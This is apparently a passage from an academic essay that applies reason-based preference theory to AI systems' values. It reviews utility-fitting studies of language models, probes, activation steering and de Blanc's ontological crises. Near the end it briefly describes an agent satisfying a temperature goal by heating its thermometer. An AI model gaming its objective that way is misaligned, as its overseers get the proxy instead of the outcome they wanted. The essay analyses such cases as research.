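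On this reading, Dietrich and List concede Strohmaier and Messerli's objection that the preferences that change in the model are not fundamental. Dietrich and List offered this reading only as an alternative interpretation in 2013, but *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), a draft of their 2016 paper, already calls the ranking of property combinations the "fundamental preference relation". Strohmaier and Messerli consider whether different formal requirements could still separate preferences from weighing, for example by allowing ties in preferences but not in weighing. They dismiss this as a technicality with no basis in practical rationality. The concession matters little if Dietrich and List want to explain why people's preferences among meals or courses change. It matters more for their claim to go beyond the standard theory, which also rests on a fixed ranking.

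Their other objection was that a fixed weighing relation rules out some conversions, such as the student Paris coming to prefer the mathematical physics course. Dietrich and List could appeal to the elegance of proofs only if they had independent evidence that she had begun to notice it, and her acquiring a new concept can provide that evidence. Suppose Paris learns what makes a proof elegant, and can now pick out the elegant proofs in a textbook as reliably as her teachers do. The elegance of the physics course could then outweigh its mathematics. This reply can be tested, because if it is right, she should still dislike a course of routine calculation. If she has come to enjoy routine calculation too, her weighing relation has changed.

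Dietrich and List's examples of conversion include a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote himself to charity. They describe him as responding to new reasons, but they leave open whether deliberation can also change how a person weighs the reasons she has. Strohmaier and Messerli give a more general reason to expect the weighing to change. They take preferences to be states of the nervous system, so whatever alters the nervous system can alter preferences directly. Their examples are heroin, brain damage, sleep deprivation, pregnancy and growing up. If a weighing relation describes something in the brain, these could alter it too. Puberty, for instance, probably affects how much properties matter to a person as well as which ones she notices.

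Strohmaier and Messerli also propose that people differ in how *committed* they are to their preferences. In another of their examples, Paris and her friend Doyle both study medicine and prefer it to physics by the same margin. Both see a patient die, which teaches them nothing new about the course. Doyle switches to physics and Paris does not, because Paris's preference is more robust and only a more intense experience would change it. Robustness is different from strength. A fickle lover has strong desires that do not last. Most people only weakly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

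Commitment may also explain why two people can acquire the same concept and only one of them stops eating meat. Suppose both valued meat at 2 and beans at 1. In Dietrich and List's model, suffering may have a weight of −3 for one and −0.5 for the other, or it may motivate only one of them. To investigate, one could offer the person who still eats meat two dishes that are identical except that only one involved suffering. If she slightly prefers the dish without suffering, the property motivates her but has little weight. If she is indifferent, it does not motivate her, or has no weight. But if she strongly prefers the dish without suffering and still chooses meat with suffering over beans, neither explanation fits if weights are additive, and it is more likely that she is unusually committed to eating meat.

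## Whether properties and weights can represent an AI system's values

The number of weights needed to write down an AI system's values in Dietrich and List's form depends on how the properties are assumed to combine. Twenty yes-or-no properties have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and an unrestricted weighing function has an entry for each. If only single properties and pairs of properties matter, 20 + 190 = 210 weights are enough, and if the weights of single properties simply add up, 20 are. None of the AI studies discussed below uses Dietrich and List's model or Bradley's, so applying the two accounts to AI systems is an inference.

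### When a few weights are enough

Dietrich and List's theorem for uncertain outcomes gives conditions under which a weighing function exists, but it does not limit the function's form. Multi-attribute utility theory gives conditions for simpler forms. Its standard text is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

The 20-weight form requires *additive independence*, which means that the agent is indifferent between any two gambles if each property is equally likely in both. Panchal's *Module 07 Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering lectures based on Keeney and Raiffa, gives a test with two gambles. Suppose an AI assistant's answers can be accurate, clear, both or neither. One gamble offers an even chance of both properties or neither. The other offers an even chance of accuracy alone or clarity alone. Each property has a probability of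 one half in both gambles, so an assistant with additive weights must be indifferent between them.

Suppose the assistant values an answer at 6 if it is accurate and clear, 2 if it is only accurate, 1 if it is only clear and 0 if it is neither. The first gamble is then worth 3 and the second 1.5. Accuracy and clarity are *complements*, since each is worth more when the other is present. If the assistant preferred the second gamble, they would be *substitutes*. Accuracy adds 2 to an unclear answer and 5 to a clear one, so it has no single weight. The assistant would prefer the first gamble to an answer that is certain to be accurate but unclear, which is worth 2. An engineer who measured each property on its own would get weights of 2 and 1, calculate the gamble's value as 1.5, and wrongly predict the opposite choice.

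The 210-weight form allows for such pairs. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles whenever they give the same joint probabilities to every pair of properties, a condition due to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Weights of 2 for accuracy, 1 for clarity and 3 for having both then represent the assistant's values. This form fails when three properties matter only in combination. For example, an assistant might object to an answer only if it concerns a dangerous material, gives practical detail and goes to someone with hostile intent. Answers with only one or two of these properties are worth 0 to it, so the weights on single properties and pairs must all be 0. An answer with all three then also gets a value of 0, even though the assistant objects to it.

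A third condition, *utility independence*, goes back to *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. It requires that preferences among gambles over some properties not depend on which other properties are present. If this holds for every set of properties, the weighing function is either additive or multiplicative. In the multiplicative form, a single number k governs all the interactions:

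1 + kW(S) = Π (1 + k w(R)), for R in S

The assistant's values fit this form with k = 1.5, since (1 + 1.5 × 2)(1 + 1.5 × 1) = 10 = 1 + 1.5 × 6. But the form cannot represent someone who likes sweetness in a fresh pear and dislikes it in a discoloured one, because whether that person likes sweetness depends on another property.

The form of the weighing function also affects how much one must know about the system's beliefs. In Jeffrey's formula, the value of an action depends on the probability of each combination of properties given that action. With additive weights, one can multiply each weight by the probability of its property and add the results, so 20 properties require only 20 probabilities for each action. The multiplicative form also uses few weights, but it generally requires the probability of every combination.

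| Weighing function for 20 properties | Numbers for values | Probabilities for each action | What the agent must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | Only that a weighing function exists |
| Multiplicative | 21 | 1,048,575 | Utility independence for every set of properties |
| Single and pairwise | 210 | 210 | Only the joint probabilities of pairs matter |
| Additive | 20 | 20 | Only the probabilities of single properties matter |

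Outside the additive form, single weights are hard to interpret. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, point out that when two terms of a utility function share an attribute, value can "flow" from one term to the other. In their example, one term scores two outcomes at 10 and 5, but an equally correct version of the same function scores them at 5 and 10. Choosing a default for each attribute, such as the absence of a property, fixes the numbers, but the default is only a convention. If the engineer listed "unclear" as a property instead of "clear", the weight of accuracy would rise from 2 to 5 and the pairwise weight would change from 3 to −3, although the assistant's preferences would be the same.

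### Properties, motivation and beliefs

A list of weights also assumes that the system distinguishes the properties on it. A weight for honesty is of little use if the system does not distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, or classifies some answers in unexpected ways. In Dietrich and List's model, we must also know which of these properties motivate the system in a given context, and we cannot determine this from its choices alone.

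The system's beliefs matter too. Suppose a research assistant can answer a question at once or search for evidence first. It gives accuracy a weight of 5 and speed a weight of 2, and thinks its answer would be accurate with probability 0.6 now and 0.9 after a search. If only the immediate answer counts as quick:

V(answer at once) = 0.6 × 5 + 2 = 5  
V(search first) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The system answers at once. If it were less confident and put the first probability at 0.4, answering at once would be worth only 4 and it would search. An engineer who sees it skip the search therefore cannot tell whether it cares too little about accuracy or is overconfident in its first answer. Raising the weight of accuracy to 8 would make it search in either case. But if overconfidence was the problem, the new weight would also make it search too often on questions where its confidence is justified.

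### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

A list of properties and weights might predict what a system will choose without describing what the system computes when it chooses, just as the colour of the cup could predict a coffee drinker's choice without being one of her reasons. Predictions may be enough as long as new situations resemble old ones. Someone who wants to change a system's values, or to trust it in an unfamiliar situation, has a greater need for a description of what it computes.

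Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes described in text, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, varied the order of the options, and treated the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model's probability of choosing x over y is then:

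P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the probability is one half when the means are equal and approaches 1 as the mean of x rises above the other mean. Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The utilities of gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes in larger models.

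These results support the predictive claim that a utility function can summarise a large model's choices. But Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate utility to each outcome, so their numbers don't predict how a model would rank an outcome outside the 500. A list of motivating properties could be used to predict such rankings, much as politeness predicted which biscuit Sen's guest would take. In Dietrich and List's terms, the study measured the preferences that a weighing relation is supposed to explain. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to studying properties when they scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. The utilities of more capable models tended to correlate more negatively with coercive power. This correlation doesn't establish how much weight the models give to coercive power, because outcomes that involve coercion may have other features that the models disfavour.

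Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether fitted utilities stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models choices among 50 outcomes, either as a bare question or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average across the models, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

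Random variation does not account for this. In a related experiment on preferences among countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the context produced significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording the question did so in 10 per cent of tests, and changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5 per cent.

Dietrich and List could say that different properties motivate the models in different contexts while the weighing function stays the same. One could test this explanation with two outcomes that each have only one property that can motivate the model. Relative to an outcome with no such property, each outcome's value is the property's full weight if the property motivates the model in that context, and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio between the two values could then become 0 or undefined, but it could not shift from, say, 10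 to 25. Such a shift would require either outcomes with several properties, only some of which stop motivating the model, or a change in the weights. Axiom 2 would provide a further test for pairs of outcomes that both lack the newly motivating property. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes, not properties, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

They also leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. A model writing a video script writes in the user's voice, and it may choose what it thinks such a person would say. In that case its beliefs about the user would differ between contexts, while its weights and motivating properties could stay the same.

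The form of the question can also matter. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines six models that turn a description of a person's preferences into numbers. The models judged flights, flats and hotels, sometimes one at a time and sometimes as a pair of offers. No single stable utility in dollars reproduced their average judgements, and the disagreement was greatest between the two types of question. A company that used such numbers to choose a flat for someone could therefore get a different result by changing how it asked the model.

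### How well a few attributes predict choices

To get from outcomes to weights, a researcher has to vary the attributes separately. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did so with invented drugs, public policies and pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, at a low, medium or high level, and neither option was at least as good as the other on all four. The researchers used 400 problems to estimate weights for each of four families of language models in two settings, and another 100 to test the predictions. Their additive rule was:

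log-odds of choosing A = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ β<sub>f</sub> d<sub>f</sub>

Here d<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the two options on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and β<sub>f</sub> is that attribute's weight. The rule predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on the test problems. A rule that gave every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2 per cent, so the estimated weights contained information about the models.

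Freedman and Toni also tried a table with a separate entry for each combination of differences, which can represent some interactions between attributes. It predicted 80.6 per cent. This suggests that additive weights lose little accuracy here, but the table cannot represent every interaction, because it also contains only differences. It treats a choice between two very safe drugs the same as one between two unsafe drugs if their other differences match. If efficacy mattered more to a model when both drugs were safe, neither the table nor the additive rule would capture that.

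The models' own reports were a poorer guide. When asked for the most important attribute in a choice, the models named the one with the largest estimated contribution 61 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were close, but in 314 cases where the two attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn from the description of the options. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated contribution changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. The experiment shows that the estimated weights identify information that affects the choice, but not that the model adds up four weighted quantities internally, which Freedman and Toni do not claim.

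Their problems were also unusually tidy. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Models favoured shorter tasks more when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. The value of brevity therefore seems to depend on the kind of task, which would take at least a pairwise weight to represent. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which may make them easier to describe in one respect, but coherent preferences need not be additive.

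Outside designed experiments, properties also tend to occur together. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) describes strong correlations among the features of the items it offers as choices, such as names, numbers and cities. A regression can then move weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts slightly better, so a low weight is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

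In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for properties without choosing them in advance. They studied data that developers use to train language models, in which people compare two responses and pick the better one. For each of seven datasets, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that described each pair of responses using typically about four of 32 features. A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis".

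Additive weights on these features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A neural network trained to predict the same choices reached 0.766. The short, readable list of features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the network's improvement over guessing. The rest may come from features missing from the list, interactions between features, or details that a short description leaves out.

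The weights describe the people who compared the responses, not any model trained on their choices, and they differed between groups. Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, while the people behind two other datasets disfavoured them. Movva and colleagues do not claim that the features caused the choices, but did show that the list can be useful to a developer. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than others of similar length. Relabelling the harmful examples associated with this feature improved the safety of a model trained on the data by 37 per cent, without reducing its general performance. A description in terms of properties thus helped to change a system even though nobody knew how the trained system computed its preferences.

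### What a model computes when it chooses

Evidence about what an AI system computes has to come from inside the system. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activity as input, to estimate the utility of an outcome. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This shows that these models contain information about utility, though they might not use it.

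In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices among thousands of tasks, then trained a probe to predict those utilities from the models' internal activity. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they then added the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. The probability that the model chose a given task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on which task received the addition. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

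This is much stronger evidence about computation than a good fit to choices, because changing the internal quantity changed the decision. The quantity also changed when the model's preferences changed. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adored cheese, the probe scored tasks about cheese higher and the model chose them more often. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual order.

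However, the direction represents how favourable a task is overall, which Gilg and colleagues contrast with descriptive information, such as that an ice cream is cold. A reason-based account would have to show how representations of particular properties contribute to the overall value. One could find the internal representation of a property such as tedium, alter it without changing the rest of the task, and measure the change in overall value. If the change were the same whatever other properties the task had, an additive weight would describe part of the computation. If the change were absent in some contexts but the same size in all the others, that would support Dietrich and List's model, in which a property can have a fixed weight but motivate the system only some of the time. Gilg and colleagues did not run this experiment, and the other studies only relate properties of the options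 to the choices.

### Values stated in concepts that a system replaces

Even a correct list of properties and weights might no longer apply if the system's concepts change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or *ontology*, and which then adopts a better model. In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it no longer has a clear way to evaluate the states in its new model.

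De Blanc proposed using a function φ to translate each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is then the expected value of the old utility function U under that distribution. He chose φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model could reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent would observe.

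He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five locations. The best translation his program found matches the two ends with the old ends, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matches the middle location with the old second or the old third, with a probability of about one half each. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

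The same method could translate a list of properties and additive weights. Suppose the agent had given a weight of 3 to being at the right-hand end of the corridor and 2 to being in the right half, which used to mean the third and fourth locations. The five new locations would then have values of about 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5. The weights stay the same, but the properties have to be translated first. The value of 1 for the middle location is also questionable, because it comes from multiplying the weight of 2 by a probability of one half. The agent knows where it is standing, and the probability only measures how well an old concept fits a new location. The old weights don't imply that a location that half fits a concept should have half the value.

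Bradley's distinction between refinement and extension also applies here. De Blanc mentions, as a less plausible answer, that the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. That would make sense if the fifth location were added beyond the place where the agent had always wanted to stand. His method favours the end itself because the agent can see when it has reached an end, so its observations at the new end match those at the old one.

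The method can pass on only the distinctions that the old model could express. If an agent's old model had a single state for a plate of chicken and its new model has two, depending on whether the bird suffered, both new states would naturally translate into the old one and have the same value. Suffering would in effect have a weight of 0. Programmers who lacked the concept could not have given it a different weight.

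De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones. A list of properties might make the task easier, since a new theory of physics could affect one property out of 20 and leave the others usable. A table of utilities, by contrast, does not show which features of a state made it valuable. A programmer could also try to define properties by what the agent observes, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected that approach for goals in general because he considered observations only a proxy for the changes people want in the world. An agent whose list gave weight to a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could satisfy it by heating the thermometer.
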